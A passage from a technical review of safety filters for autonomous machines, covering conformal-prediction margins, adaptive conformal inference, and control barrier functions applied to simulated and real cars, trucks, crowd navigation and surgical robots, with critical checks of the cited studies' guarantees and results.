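This applies adversarially robust conformal prediction, which adds an allowance to the quantile to account for changes an adversary may make to the data within known limits. Here the change of controller, rather than an adversary, alters the data.

If κ is less than 1, the smallest solution is

r' = (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r,

r' = (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q < r.

Suppose κ = 0.2, the current margin is 1 and the new quantile is 1.5. The next margin is then (1.5 − 0.2)/0.8 = 1.625. This exceeds the quantile by 0.125, a fifth of the 0.625 increase in the margin. If the quantile is 0.7 instead, the margin falls only to 0.75. For the car with weak brakes, which starts with no margin and a quantile of 0.2 m/s², the rule gives the correct margin of 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 m/s² in one step.

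If κ is 1 or more and the quantile exceeds the current margin, no increase in the margin is enough, because each extra unit may cause at least one more unit of error. This happens in the example with the wrong sign, where one unit of margin adds at least two units of error near the boundary. The method therefore cannot find a large enough margin for that system, but a designer with an accurate estimate of κ would know not to use it there.

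In each episode, the designer runs the machine several times under the current filter, computes the new quantile, and uses the update rule to set the margin for the next episode. The first filter need not be safe, so the first batch of runs may have to take place in simulation or on a test track. After each episode, with confidence 1 − δ over that episode's calibration data, the next filter keeps the machine in C for a whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. This confidence applies to each episode separately. For 20 episodes with δ = 0.05, the union bound on the probability of at least one misleading calibration set is 1, so it gives no assurance that all 20 filters meet the target. The update rule also does not check whether the actuators can support each new margin.

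Guaranteeing that the margins settle requires a stricter condition. Ideally they approach r*, the margin that equals the (1 − ε)-quantile of the errors it produces. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from the sampling error in the quantile, each episode multiplies the distance to r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ). This factor is below 1 only if κ is less than 1/3. It is 0.5 for κ = 0.2 and 0.86 for κ = 0.3. If the sampling error never exceeds c, the margins end up within c/(1 − 3κ) of r*, which is 2.5c for κ = 0.2 and 10c for κ = 0.3. For κ between 1/3 and 1, each new margin still has its probability guarantee, but the theorem does not rule out that the margins keep oscillating.

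### How large κ can be

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive κ from Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast the true equations of motion, the model and the controller change with the state and the input. Two runs that start at the same state under slightly different filters drift apart, and the difference in state then makes the inputs differ further. In the worst case the gap grows exponentially, so the bound contains a factor of e^(ΛT), where T is the run length and Λ is a rate that depends on the Lipschitz constants.

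If all of these constants equal 1, κ is e^(2T), which is 7.4 for a one-second run and about 22,000 for a five-second run. The method would then be useless even for very short runs. The true sensitivity is often much smaller, because a controller that steers towards a target brings neighbouring runs together, an effect the bound does not account for. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating κ from calibration runs instead and adding a further failure probability in case the estimate is too low. The guarantee then depends on how well those runs capture the worst sensitivity.

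In their experiments, κ is set to 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6. The value 0.3 is used in a simulated maze with 12-second runs, where the nominal controller's gain of 0.6 per second alone makes the exponential factor at least e^7.2, or about 1,300. The formula would put κ in the hundreds, so this experiment tests the update rule without the theorem's guarantee.

### Results of the episodic method

All three case studies are simulations. One concerns the stability of an inverted pendulum and uses a control Lyapunov function. In the second, a point whose velocity the controller sets moves through the maze of 17 round obstacles, and near each obstacle the true velocity is rotated relative to the commanded one by up to 32 degrees. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compared their rule with three alternatives: no margin, a margin calibrated once, and a margin recalibrated in every episode without the allowance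 for the change of controller. These are the results after 10 episodes for the pendulum and 20 for the maze, with ε = 0.1 in both:

| | No margin | Calibrated once | Recalibrated, no allowance | Recalibrated with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: margin | 0 | 0.5271 | 0.5272 | 0.5282 |
| Pendulum: runs with error within margin | 0% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Pendulum: stable runs | 36% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
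| Maze: margin | 0 | 2.246 | 2.336 | 2.380 |
| Maze: runs with error within margin | – | 66.8% | 87.2% | 99.8% |
| Maze: runs without collision | 26.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the pendulum, the choice of method makes no practical difference. In the maze, the two simpler methods miss the 90 per cent target, so the distribution shift is real. The new rule corrects for it with a margin only 6 per cent larger than the one calibrated once. But no run with any of the three margins ended in a collision, which is possible because only errors towards an obstacle are dangerous. Neither experiment shows a safety failure that the allowance prevented.

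In the third case study, simulated quadcopters have to fly between columns with a radius of 2 m, and a reinforcement-learning policy steers them towards the goal but ignores the columns. The filter uses a fourth-order barrier so that it can adjust the thrust of each motor. A larger margin makes the quadcopters stop and start more abruptly, and the model is less accurate in such manoeuvres because it leaves out damping. With the initial margin of 2, the quadcopters tried to fly around the whole group of columns. Calibrating once on those flights reduced the margin to 0.671, and the quadcopters then entered the course but got stuck.

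Repeated updates reduced the margin until the quadcopters flew through consistently and kept the required distance. The error estimate from the calibration runs had been too high, so updating the margin over the episodes made the filter less conservative. The convergence theorem does not apply at κ = 0.6, because the distance to r* could triple in each episode, but the margins still settled.

### Other agents that react

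People and other robots can also react to a change of controller. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) developed the episodic approach for this problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their running example is a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. The score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during a run. The car must stay outside a tube around the pedestrian's predicted path, and the margin is the tube's radius. If the car uses a smaller radius and drives faster, the pedestrian may no longer behave as in the old recordings.

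The same remedy applies, with a bound on how far the pedestrian's path can shift when the car's plan changes. The method also needs an initial radius that is known to be safe, such as 2 m in the example. The bound requires the pedestrian's motion to change gradually with the car's, which is questionable for someone at the kerb deciding whether to cross, because a small change in the car's speed may reverse that decision and shift the path by several metres.

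Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to teams of cooperating robots of different classes, such as drones and ground vehicles. The errors of robots in the same mission depend on one another, so they cannot count as separate calibration samples. The method instead computes one score per mission for each class. If five robots take part and one error is allowed to exceed the margin, the score is the fourth-smallest of the five errors. Twenty such missions yield 20 samples, not 100. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a finite margin requires at least 29 missions.

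The ranks come from the exact calculation for δ, not from the stricter formula that the single-robot method uses. Each class has its own margin, but the drones' margin can affect the ground vehicles' errors, so the allowance for each class grows with the combined change in all the margins. If no set of margins satisfies all the inequalities, the team returns to an initial conservative set. Cherenson and Panagou assume this initial set meets the target in every episode. They apply the method to carrying a shared load, flying in formation around obstacles and tracking a target.

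### Adjusting the failure level during operation

Adaptive conformal inference does without episodes and sensitivity bounds. It treats the failure level as a quantity to correct at every step while the machine runs. At step t the margin is the (1 − ε_t)-quantile of all the scores so far. After the step, the computer observes the actual error and sets

ε_{t+1} = ε_t + λ(ε − m_t),

where m_t is 1 if the error exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and λ is a learning rate. With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers ε_t by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the margin, and any other step raises it by 0.01.

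The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

number of misses = εT + (ε₁ − ε_{T+1})/λ.

Once ε_t falls below zero, the rule makes the margin infinite. The next step cannot be a miss, so ε_t never falls below −λ. The number of misses is therefore at most εT + (ε₁ + λ)/λ. With the values above and ε₁ = 0.2, there are at most 205 misses in 1,000 steps, even if the controller changes, the road freezes or other drivers react. In the long run, the fraction of steps that are misses approaches ε or stays below it.

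A controller can meet this average and still crash. For example, suppose a car's filter updates ten times a second with the same settings, and its brakes perform as the model predicts for eight seconds on a dry road. After these 80 steps without a miss, ε_t has risen from 0.2 to 1 and the margin is zero. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 m from a stationary vehicle, when it drives onto ice. As in the earlier example, the ice limits braking to 2 m/s², so the car needs 100 m to stop. Even if it immediately brakes as hard as the ice allows, it hits the vehicle after 1.9 seconds at 16 m/s.

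At that point, misses make up about 19 per cent of the steps, still below the 20 per cent target. The margin would have covered the new error only after 20 misses, or two seconds, on the ice. A higher learning rate would shorten this delay, but no margin chosen after the car reaches the ice can make up the missing distance. The recorded average also counts this collision the same as a harmless prediction error.

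Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, call this defect "severity-blindness". They replace m_t in the update with m_t(1 + βc), where c is the cost of any safety violation at that step, scaled between 0 and 1, and β is a weight. With β = 5 and the settings above, a harmless miss still lowers ε_t by 0.04, but the worst violation lowers it by 0.29. They aim to limit the average cost of violations as well as their frequency, and report that both were lower than with the ordinary rule in all their experiments. The correction still comes after the violation, so it is more useful for a machine that can recover from a brief violation than for one that may not, such as a car on ice.

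### An adaptive switching filter

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method to set the threshold of a switching filter called ACoFi. Like the earlier ensemble of filters, ACoFi switches to a learned emergency controller when a learned Hamilton–Jacobi value falls below a threshold, but it recalculates that threshold at every step from the errors so far.

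The score is how far the network's prediction for an action exceeded a value calculated one step later. That value also comes largely from the network, because the machine has only camera images and no measurement of how safe its state really is. If the network wrongly gives high values to two successive states, the score can be zero even though a collision is already unavoidable. Huriot and colleagues therefore call the result a soft guarantee. In the long run, at most a fraction ε of steps under the nominal controller lead to a learned value below the chosen level.

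They tested the filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers left, right or straight ahead past two obstacles. Some tests added random disturbances to the speed or steering that were absent from the training. With ε = 0.2 and 16 runs of about 600 steps per condition, the average numbers of steps were:

| Disturbance | Low value, no filter | Low value, fixed threshold | Low value, ACoFi | Emergency control, fixed threshold | Emergency control, ACoFi |
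|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

ACoFi had fewer steps with a low value in every condition, but it also used the emergency controller more. A higher fixed threshold would have done both, so these results do not show whether the benefit came from adapting or from being more cautious.

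The second test is more convincing on this point. A simulated car with two driven wheels had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each method. With the fixed threshold, the learned value was below zero for an average of 140 steps, compared with 54 for ACoFi at ε = 0.5 and 20 at ε = 0.1. The filters used the emergency controller for a similar number of steps, 435 with the fixed threshold and between 416 and 463 with ACoFi. The theorem explains little of this improvement, since at ε = 0.5 it would allow hundreds of low values. The filtered cars reached only about one goal per run, compared with 5.9 for the unfiltered car. Both tests count low values of the learned function rather than collisions, so neither would reveal an error that the network makes consistently.

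## Road vehicles

A barrier for a car in traffic depends on quantities the car's controller cannot influence, above all the speed of the vehicle ahead. The feasibility assumption is therefore partly an assumption about other drivers. It also depends on the car's brakes, which respond later and less accurately than the model predicts.

### Cruise control and lane keeping in simulation

Ames and colleagues simulated a 1,650 kg car with a desired speed of 22 m/s. It starts at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. For comfort, neither its acceleration nor its braking may exceed 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²). The headway barrier D − 1.8v can demand more than that, so they replaced it with one derived from an emergency stop. Suppose that both cars brake from now on as hard as their limits allow. For each later time t, add the distance lost to the car ahead by then to the headway that the rule requires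 at the car's remaining speed. The largest of these sums is the gap the car needs now:

h = D − max over t of [distance lost by time t + 1.8·v(t)].

For a slightly more cautious version of this barrier, they write out the proof that full braking always satisfies the barrier inequality, so feasibility is proven for their model rather than assumed. In the simulation, the car began to brake earlier than under the headway barrier and satisfied both the headway rule and the force limits.

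The required gap depends strongly on how hard the proof assumes the car ahead can brake. If both cars travel at 22 m/s and can brake at 0.25 g, the required gap is the ordinary headway of 39.6 m. If the car ahead can brake at 0.8 g, the gap rises to 71.8 m, which is long enough that other drivers are likely to cut in. The gap grows because the controlled car is still limited to 0.25 g for comfort. If the filter may brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency, 39.6 m is enough. The proof also assumes that the controlled car reacts instantly. In the 71.8 m case, a half-second delay would add another 11 m.

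The lane-keeping design uses the stopping distance sideways. An American lane is 12 feet wide and a typical car 6 feet, which leaves about 0.9 m on either side. If y is the displacement from the centre of the lane and the car is drifting outwards at speed s, the barrier is

h = 0.9 − |y| − s²/(2a), with a = 0.3 g.

This permits a sideways speed of up to 2.3 m/s in the centre of the lane and up to 1.3 m/s at 0.6 m from the centre. Accelerating back towards the centre at 0.3 g keeps h from falling, so the feasibility assumption holds here too, provided the tyres can supply the force. The simulated car followed a curved road at a constant 27.7 m/s and stayed within both limits.

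The acceleration limit in this design applies to motion relative to the lane. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, following the road at 27.7 m/s requires another 0.16 g, so the tyres may have to supply 0.46 g in total. They can do so on a dry road but not on an icy one. The model also assumes that tyre force is proportional to slip angle, which is not true near the limit of grip.

Ames and colleagues treated the two problems separately and left their combination to future work, but a real car brakes and steers with the same tyres. *Safe and Feasible Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernabei, 2025) handles both with two quadratic programs in sequence. The first chooses the steering, and the second chooses the driving or braking force with the steering fixed. Because high-order barriers alone can become infeasible when the inputs are bounded, Bernabei adds a calculation from viability theory,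 which restricts the acceleration now so that the car can still respect its position and speed limits later.

A second design models the vehicle's motion as a chain of integrators whose input is the snap, the second derivative of acceleration. In simulation, the barriers without the viability bound required more snap than the vehicle could deliver, which in practice might have prevented it from stopping in time. With the bound, the vehicle braked earlier and more gently. Both designs approximate the set of states from which the vehicle can stay safe, so the guarantee holds only if the approximation contains no state outside that set. Bernabei ran the experiments on a small LIMO robot instead of a full-size car.

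### A truck that brakes differently from its model

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a barrier filter on a full-size truck, a class-8 tractor without a trailer. The paper describes them as the first experimental evaluation of such a design on an automotive system. The truck received the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio. In each run, a human driver steered while the truck followed at 16 m/s until that vehicle braked hard. To make the runs comparable, the researchers fed the truck's computer a recording of one such manoeuvre and measured safety against the recording.

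The barrier is h = D − ρ(v, w), where the required gap ρ is a quadratic function of the truck's speed v and the leader's speed w. The required gap is 21.5 m when both travel at 16 m/s and 2 m when both stand still. In simulation the filter kept h above zero, but on the real truck it consistently failed to, because the truck's acceleration lagged behind the command and at times differed from it by about 4 m/s².

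They then added the quadratic margin known from input-to-state safety, κ(L_g h)², with a coefficient that shrinks as the gap grows:

κ = κ₀e^(−λh).

For the theoretical bound they assumed an error of at most 4.5 m/s². They tried nine pairs of κ₀ and λ, with three runs each. The table lists them by how much farther back the truck followed before the braking began, compared with the intended 25 m:

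| κ₀ (m/s³) | λ (1/m) | Extra following distance | Guaranteed lower bound on h | Lowest measured h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0 | 25.4 m | −40.5 m | 22.1 m |
| 0.33 | 0 | 6.2 m | −151.9 m | 3.0 m |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.7 m | −4.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.25 | 0 | 4.7 m | −202.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 1.25 | 0.25 | 4.3 m | −7.0 m | 0.8 m |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3.5 m | −253.1 m | −0.5 m |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3.1 m | −7.6 m | −0.9 m |
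| 1.25 | 0.35 | 2.2 m | −5.6 m | −1.0 m |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.2 m | −3.8 m | −1.3 m |

The truck stayed in the safe set in five of the nine settings. In those five it followed at least 4.3 m farther back than intended, while in the four that failed the extra distance was at most 3.5 m. The margin may therefore have worked largely by giving the truck extra distance from the start. The experiments do not include a plain filter with a larger required gap, which would have been a useful comparison.

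The theoretical bound predicts the outcome poorly. The setting with the strongest guarantee, −3.8 m, had the worst measured result. Even that guarantee does not exclude a collision. At standstill the barrier requires a gap of only 2 m, so h = −3.8 m would mean the vehicles overlap by 1.8 m. The error bound is an observed maximum plus some allowance, with no stated probability. It also comes from runs without the margin, so it may not hold for the new filter.

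Alan and colleagues checked the barrier inequality graphically for leaders that brake at up to 10 m/s², but they set no limit on the truck's own braking, so the design did not address feasibility under a brake limit. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (Alan, He and colleagues, 2022) gives a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² for a truck of the same model. Braking that hard, the truck needs 32 m to stop from 16 m/s, but at that speed the barrier accepts a gap of 27.3 m to a stationary vehicle. From there the truck would hit the vehicle at about 6 m/s even with perfect brakes. The recorded manoeuvre tested only one path through the safe set, so states like this one have to be checked by calculation.

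### From the test track to the highway

The second truck study uses a simpler filter. A cruise-control barrier only sets an upper limit on the acceleration, so the nearest safe input is the smaller of the proposed acceleration and that limit. Alan and colleagues keep this minimum but replace the barrier's limit with the output of a cruise controller that earlier experiments had shown to be safe. This lets an engineer reuse a controller with a long test record, but the filter is only as safe as that controller. Alan and colleagues remark that, for a given required gap, the cruise controller would satisfy the barrier inequality with suitable parameters, but they do not specify such a gap or verify the inequality.

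The nominal controller saves energy by choosing a speed profile to suit the hills. On a closed 3 km track in Indiana, the truck followed a recorded leader that slowed down and stopped several times, and later a real car that repeated the same manoeuvres. Each configuration with the recorded leader ran 8 to 10 times. The gap to the leader never reached zero, and the truck used 18 per cent less energy with the filtered controller than with the safe cruise controller alone. A positive gap is a weaker criterion than h ≥ 0, which also requires a safe following distance. For ten runs without a collision, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the collision probability per run is 26 per cent.

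The truck then drove on Interstate 75 among ordinary traffic, at set speeds between 25 and 32 m/s. It used radar to track the nearest vehicle and radio to receive data from a connected car driven by a team member. A human driver again steered. Alan and colleagues report that the truck drove efficiently without violating safety.

Their parameters show that this result depended heavily on the other drivers. At a steady 30 m/s, the safe cruise controller settles 42.5 m behind the vehicle ahead, and on the highway the commanded braking was limited to 3 m/s². If the vehicle ahead braked to a standstill at 6 m/s², it would stop after 75 m, leaving the truck 117.5 m to stop when it needs 150 m. Even if the truck braked at its limit from the first instant, it would hit the vehicle at 14 m/s unless the human driver intervened. An uneventful drive on a public road includes few or no such events, so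 it provides little evidence of how the controller would handle them.

### Barriers inside a driving network

The filters described so far correct the commands of a finished controller. A BarrierNet makes the quadratic program the last layer of the neural network, so the network is trained with the correction in place. Training requires the derivative of the corrected command with respect to every output of the earlier layers, and this derivative can be computed from the quadratic program almost everywhere.

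The headway barrier shows what such a layer can learn. When the filter has to intervene, the command is

u = (w − v + γh)/1.8.

At such a state, a small change to the proposal has no effect, so training cannot improve it. But if an earlier layer also outputs the gain γ, training can adjust the gain. In the example of the car at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another at 15 m/s, h is 4 m and a gain of 0.5 leads to braking at 1.67 m/s². If a human expert braked at only 1 m/s², imitation would push the gain towards 0.8. The network learns from demonstrations how early to brake. The barrier theorem still holds as long as the gain stays positive and bounded.

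A gain learned this way may fit the demonstrations but require more braking than the vehicle can deliver, since the network learns a large gain from drivers who brake late. The program can therefore be infeasible even though it is differentiable.

*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2022) extends BarrierNets, previously studied with shallow networks, to policies that drive from camera images, aiming to guarantee their safety in closed loop. But if the distances in the barrier come from images, the BarrierNet layer needs a margin for perception errors, like any other safety filter. A closed-loop drive without a collision then reflects both the perception and the barrier, and does not show how much each contributed.

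### What other road users might do

For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, assuming a limit on its braking is enough to prove feasibility, but traffic from the side requires further assumptions. When a car cuts in, the gap D jumps to a smaller value. The barrier theorem does not cover jumps, because h can go from positive to negative without passing through the states where the filter would have braked. A designer has to assume a minimum gap and a maximum speed difference at the moment of the cut-in, and require h ≥ 0 immediately after it.

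A car must limit its speed when passing a pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose that the pedestrian stands 2 m from the car's path and the car can brake at 6 m/s² but not swerve. At speed v, the car can stop in time if the pedestrian's crossing point is more than v²/12 away. If the point is closer, the front of the car reaches it within v/12 seconds if the car keeps its speed. The pedestrian must take at least that long to reach the car's path, so the car may travel at up to 16 m/s if the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s. If the designer allows for someone running at 3 m/s, the limit drops to 8 m/s (29 km/h), and the car would have to drive that slowly beside every busy pavement.

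Information from roadside infrastructure can replace some of these assumptions. Bernabei also considers intersections where the driver's view is blocked and the infrastructure reports whether another vehicle is there. In simulation, the car stopped before entering an occupied intersection. With this setup, the guarantee depends on the infrastructure detecting every vehicle and on its messages arriving in time.

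### Conformal margins on forecasts

A conformal margin on a forecast can replace the worst-case assumption about another driver. In the cruise-control example at 22 m/s, the gap was 71.8 m for a leader that can brake at 0.8 g. If recorded drives gave a conformal bound of 3 m/s² on the leader's braking at ε = 0.05, the gap would shrink to 39.6 m. As with the icy drives, the bound leaves out the most important cases, in which the leader brakes hardest.

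*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) applies the idea to a robot that moves through a group of other agents. A neural network predicts where each agent will be over the next seven steps of 0.1 seconds. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a radius for each step, and the robot has to stay at least that radius plus 0.5 m away from each predicted position. The filter is a second neural network, trained to stay close to the path of the original reinforcement-learning controller while keeping these distances. It is not a barrier filter, but its margin would work equally well in a barrier that measures the distance to another road user.

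They tested it in simulation with two, four and six other agents, in 1,000 runs each. With four agents the results were:

| Controller | Collisions | Runs that timed out | Mean time to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 49 | 14 | 7.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning, filtered | 10 | 8 | 8.3 s |
| Rule-based | 3 | 27 | 8.7 s |
| Rule-based, filtered | 2 | 15 | 8.4 s |

The filter prevented four fifths of the learned controller's collisions but made it 0.8 seconds slower. The more conservative rule-based controller had fewer collisions even without a filter, but got stuck more often. Strawn and colleagues also trained a filter with margins from a Gaussian model. The Gaussian intervals covered every position instead of 99 per cent, and the mean time to the goal rose to 10.1 seconds.

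The paper points out that 10 collisions in 1,000 runs match the chosen failure probability of 0.01, but the theorem does not explain this agreement. Training only penalizes violations of the distances, so the filter may still violate them, and nothing shows that a path keeping these distances exists when several agents close in. The finite margins in the experiments also cannot come from the calibration as described. To cover a whole run of 80 steps, the method divides 0.01 by 80 and applies the rank formula to 1,000 calibration runs. This gives rank 1,001, one more than the number of scores, so the margin should be infinite. A finite margin requires at least 7,999 runs. Dividing by the seven forecast steps instead, for example, would select the largest of the 1,000 scores, but it would cover only a single forecast. With one score per run, suitably scaled across the steps, 99 runs would have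 been enough for a finite margin that covers the whole run.

The method also assumes that the other agents do not react to the robot. As a check, Strawn and colleagues grouped runs by how close the agents came to one another and found similar prediction errors in all but the most widely spaced group. This is reassuring about interactions in general, but it does not test whether the agents react when the filter changes the robot's behaviour, a problem that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues later took up.

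Calibration data for a road would have to include how people react to the filtered car. In the simulations, all the other agents follow the same learned policy, which imitates polite pedestrians. Real crossings have a mix of children, cyclists and people looking at their phones, and the mix changes with the time of day and the weather. Recordings from cars with human drivers would capture this mix, but they would show how people react to human drivers rather than to the filtered car. The best match is data from the filtered car on the streets where it will operate, but a manufacturer can collect that data only after it has some other reason to consider the car safe enough to drive there.

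### How close this is to production

None of these studies documents a production vehicle whose commands pass through a control barrier function. The highway truck carried a commercial device that calculates energy-saving speeds, but the device supplied the proposals, not the safety check. The device's algorithm is confidential. Other manufacturers may also keep their control software confidential, so some production vehicles may use barrier functions without any published record of it.

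The truck experiments are the strongest evidence here for full-size vehicles, but they cover only braking and acceleration. They used a tractor that weighs 9,000 kg without a trailer. A loaded trailer can multiply that mass several times and change how the brakes respond, so the 4.5 m/s² error bound would need new measurements before use in freight. No full-size vehicle in these studies has run with both a barrier verified under its brake limits and an error margin calibrated to a stated probability. The simulated cruise control of Ames and colleagues has the verified barrier but not the calibrated margin.

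## Surgical robots

Surgical instruments move slowly, so weak actuators are a smaller problem for them than for a car with limited brakes. *Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) notes that surgical robots are commonly controlled through joint velocity commands, which is adequate as long as accelerations stay low. Under such control, an instrument at rest outside a fixed forbidden region stays safe without corrective action. It is harder to describe where the instrument may go and to keep that description correct while the tissue moves.

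### Limits set by the anatomy

The simplest limit is a forbidden region around a vessel or nerve, like the sphere in the running example. Surgical robotics used such regions, called "virtual fixtures" or "active constraints", before barrier functions took their present form. Many earlier designs act only when the tool reaches the boundary, which can cause sudden accelerations. Marinho and colleagues instead limit the tool's speed of approach in proportion to the remaining distance, which is the barrier inequality with a linear α.

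Barriers need to cover an instrument's shaft as well as its tip. Instruments for operations through the nose or deep in the brain are 100 to 300 mm long and 3 to 4 mm thick, and they work in a cone 20 to 30 mm wide. The surgeon sees little more than the tips, so the shafts can strike tissue or each other out of view. A designer can cover each shaft with spheres and give every sphere its own barrier. The computation is manageable. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports enforcing 168 barriers at once on a robot arm, at more than 1,000 updates per second.

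A surgical robot may also have to limit how deep a needle goes. To deliver a drug under the retina, the needle has to pass the retina's inner surface and stop above the pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that do not regenerate. The retina is about 100 to 570 µm thick, and a surgeon's hand tremor is about 182 µm. The needle also deforms the tissue it enters, so *Real-time Deformation-aware Control for Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injection under iOCT Guidance* (2024) defines the target depth relative to the inner surface and the epithelium, and remeasures their positions nine times a second.

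A learned model's predictions are reliable only near the states in its training data, which adds a limit unrelated to anatomy.

### A learned policy inside two barriers

*SSP* (Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy; Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) combines a forbidden region with a limit of this second kind. The state s is the position and orientation of the instrument's tip, and the input u is its commanded linear and angular velocity. The design has five parts.

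First, a neural network learns the functions f and g in s' = f(s) + g(s)u. During training, the computer integrates this equation from a recorded state over ten steps of 0.1 seconds, compares the result with the recording, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Each task supplies 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. A separate network models only the position and is used with the forbidden region.

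The error bound E₁ is the largest observed difference between the true and predicted rates of change of the state, and the error bound E₂ is the largest observed error in predicting the state one step ahead. Each step lasts 0.1 seconds, so E₂ is close to a tenth of E₁ throughout the results.

The third part is the barrier for the forbidden region. For a sphere with center c and radius R, it is h = ‖p − c‖² − R². The filter tightens the barrier inequality by ‖∇h‖E₁ and requires the tightened inequality to hold at every state within E₂ of the measured one.

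The fourth part is a barrier that keeps the tool near the demonstrations:

h_T(s) = d² − (distance from s to the nearest demonstrated state)².

Its inequality receives the same two allowances. Finally, the usual quadratic program enforces both inequalities.

Hu and colleagues tried three nominal controllers. The first is a reinforcement-learning policy guided by demonstrations. The second is a diffusion policy, a network that imitates the demonstrations by refining random noise step by step into an action. The third uses a control Lyapunov function to follow a prescribed path.

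### Results in simulation and on a real robot

The four simulated tasks were reaching a needle, picking it up, retrieving a piece of gauze, and moving a block from one peg to another. Each task had one version with a spherical forbidden zone and one with a cylindrical zone, and each controller ran 60 times per version. Averaged over the eight versions, the results were:

| Nominal controller | Collisions, unfiltered | Collisions, filtered | Success without collision, unfiltered | Success without collision, filtered |
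|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69% | 0% | 24% | 77% |
| Diffusion policy | 87% | 7% | 10% | 41% |
| Path follower | 87% | 3% | 6% | 68% |

The filter greatly reduced collisions with every controller. With the reinforcement-learning policy there were none in 60 runs, which is still compatible with a collision probability of up to 4.9 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The filtered diffusion policy's highest collision rate was 18 per cent, in the gauze task with the cylinder. Hu and colleagues report a positive average safety margin for that condition, but individual runs can enter the zone even when the average is positive.

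Even with the filter, collisions were more frequent with the cylinder than with the sphere: 11 against 3 per cent for the diffusion policy, and 6 against 0 per cent for the path follower. The formula for the cylinder's barrier may contribute to this difference. A tool is safe if it is beside the cylinder or beyond its ends, so the barrier is a smooth approximation to the larger of two functions. The paper does not specify the formula, but a common one always lies slightly above the true maximum, which would make a thin strip inside the cylinder's rim count as safe.

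Some filtered policies usually avoided collisions but often failed to complete the task. In the needle-picking task with the cylinder, the diffusion policy succeeded in 12 per cent of runs and collided in 5 per cent, so in 83 per cent it did neither. The same policy picks up the needle 99 per cent of the time when collisions do not count. The paper's claim that safety reduces performance only slightly fits the reinforcement-learning policy much better than the diffusion policy.

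In a separate test on a straight path, the average clearance fell from 9.9 to 4.8 cm as the gain γ rose from 5 to 25 per second. Near the zone, the filter permits an approach speed of about γ times the clearance, and the tool holds that speed for one time step of 0.1 seconds. At γ = 25 per second, it could travel 2.5 times the remaining clearance before the next correction. Any gain above 10 per second therefore needs an additional margin at this step length, even with a perfect model.

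Hu and colleagues transferred the model and policy unchanged from simulation to a real da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical system. They placed a forbidden zone between the tool and its target, either a sphere of radius 40 mm or a cylinder of radius 34 mm. In 10 trials, the unfiltered reinforcement-learning policy entered the zone every time and the filtered one never did. As with the truck, ten runs without a failure are weak evidence. In another demonstration, the path follower cut along a line on a model lung while avoiding a protected sphere of radius 90 mm.

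### What the safety theorem needs

Hu and colleagues state a theorem that, given the learned model and the two error bounds, a robot starting in a safe state stays safe under this filter. Collisions still occurred in the tests with the filter on, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions failed.

The error bounds are the first weak point. If n runs were kept out of training, their largest error would cover an exchangeable new run with probability n/(n + 1) by the conformal rank formula, or 99 per cent for 100 runs. The paper defines its bound as the largest error within a trajectory, and a single trajectory would give a probability of only one half. The 100 demonstrations cannot serve as the held-out runs because the model was fitted to them.

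The filter also causes a distribution shift. The paper's algorithm fixes both bounds before the filter starts, but the errors can rise or fall afterwards. In the paper's results, the filter raised the diffusion policy's error in the rate of change in all eight versions of the tasks. In the peg task with the sphere, this error rose from 0.0059 to 0.0657, a factor of 11. The path follower's errors fell in all eight versions.

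If these errors concern position alone, they amount to 5.9 and 65.7 mm/s. With a protected sphere of 40 mm radius and γ = 5 per second, a margin for the smaller error would let the tool hover 1.2 mm from the surface. A margin for the larger error would keep it 15 mm away, which is most of the available width in an operation through the nose. However, larger errors did not always lead to collisions, as the diffusion policy had its largest error in the peg task with the sphere but no collisions there.

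The proof relies on the task-region barrier to keep the model's error below E₁, but being near the demonstrations does not guarantee this by itself. If the error can change by at most L per unit of state, the error at a distance d from the data may be as large as E₁ + Ld. With d = 0.5, the value in the experiments, even an L of 0.1 would add 0.05, about ten times the diffusion policy's unfiltered errors.

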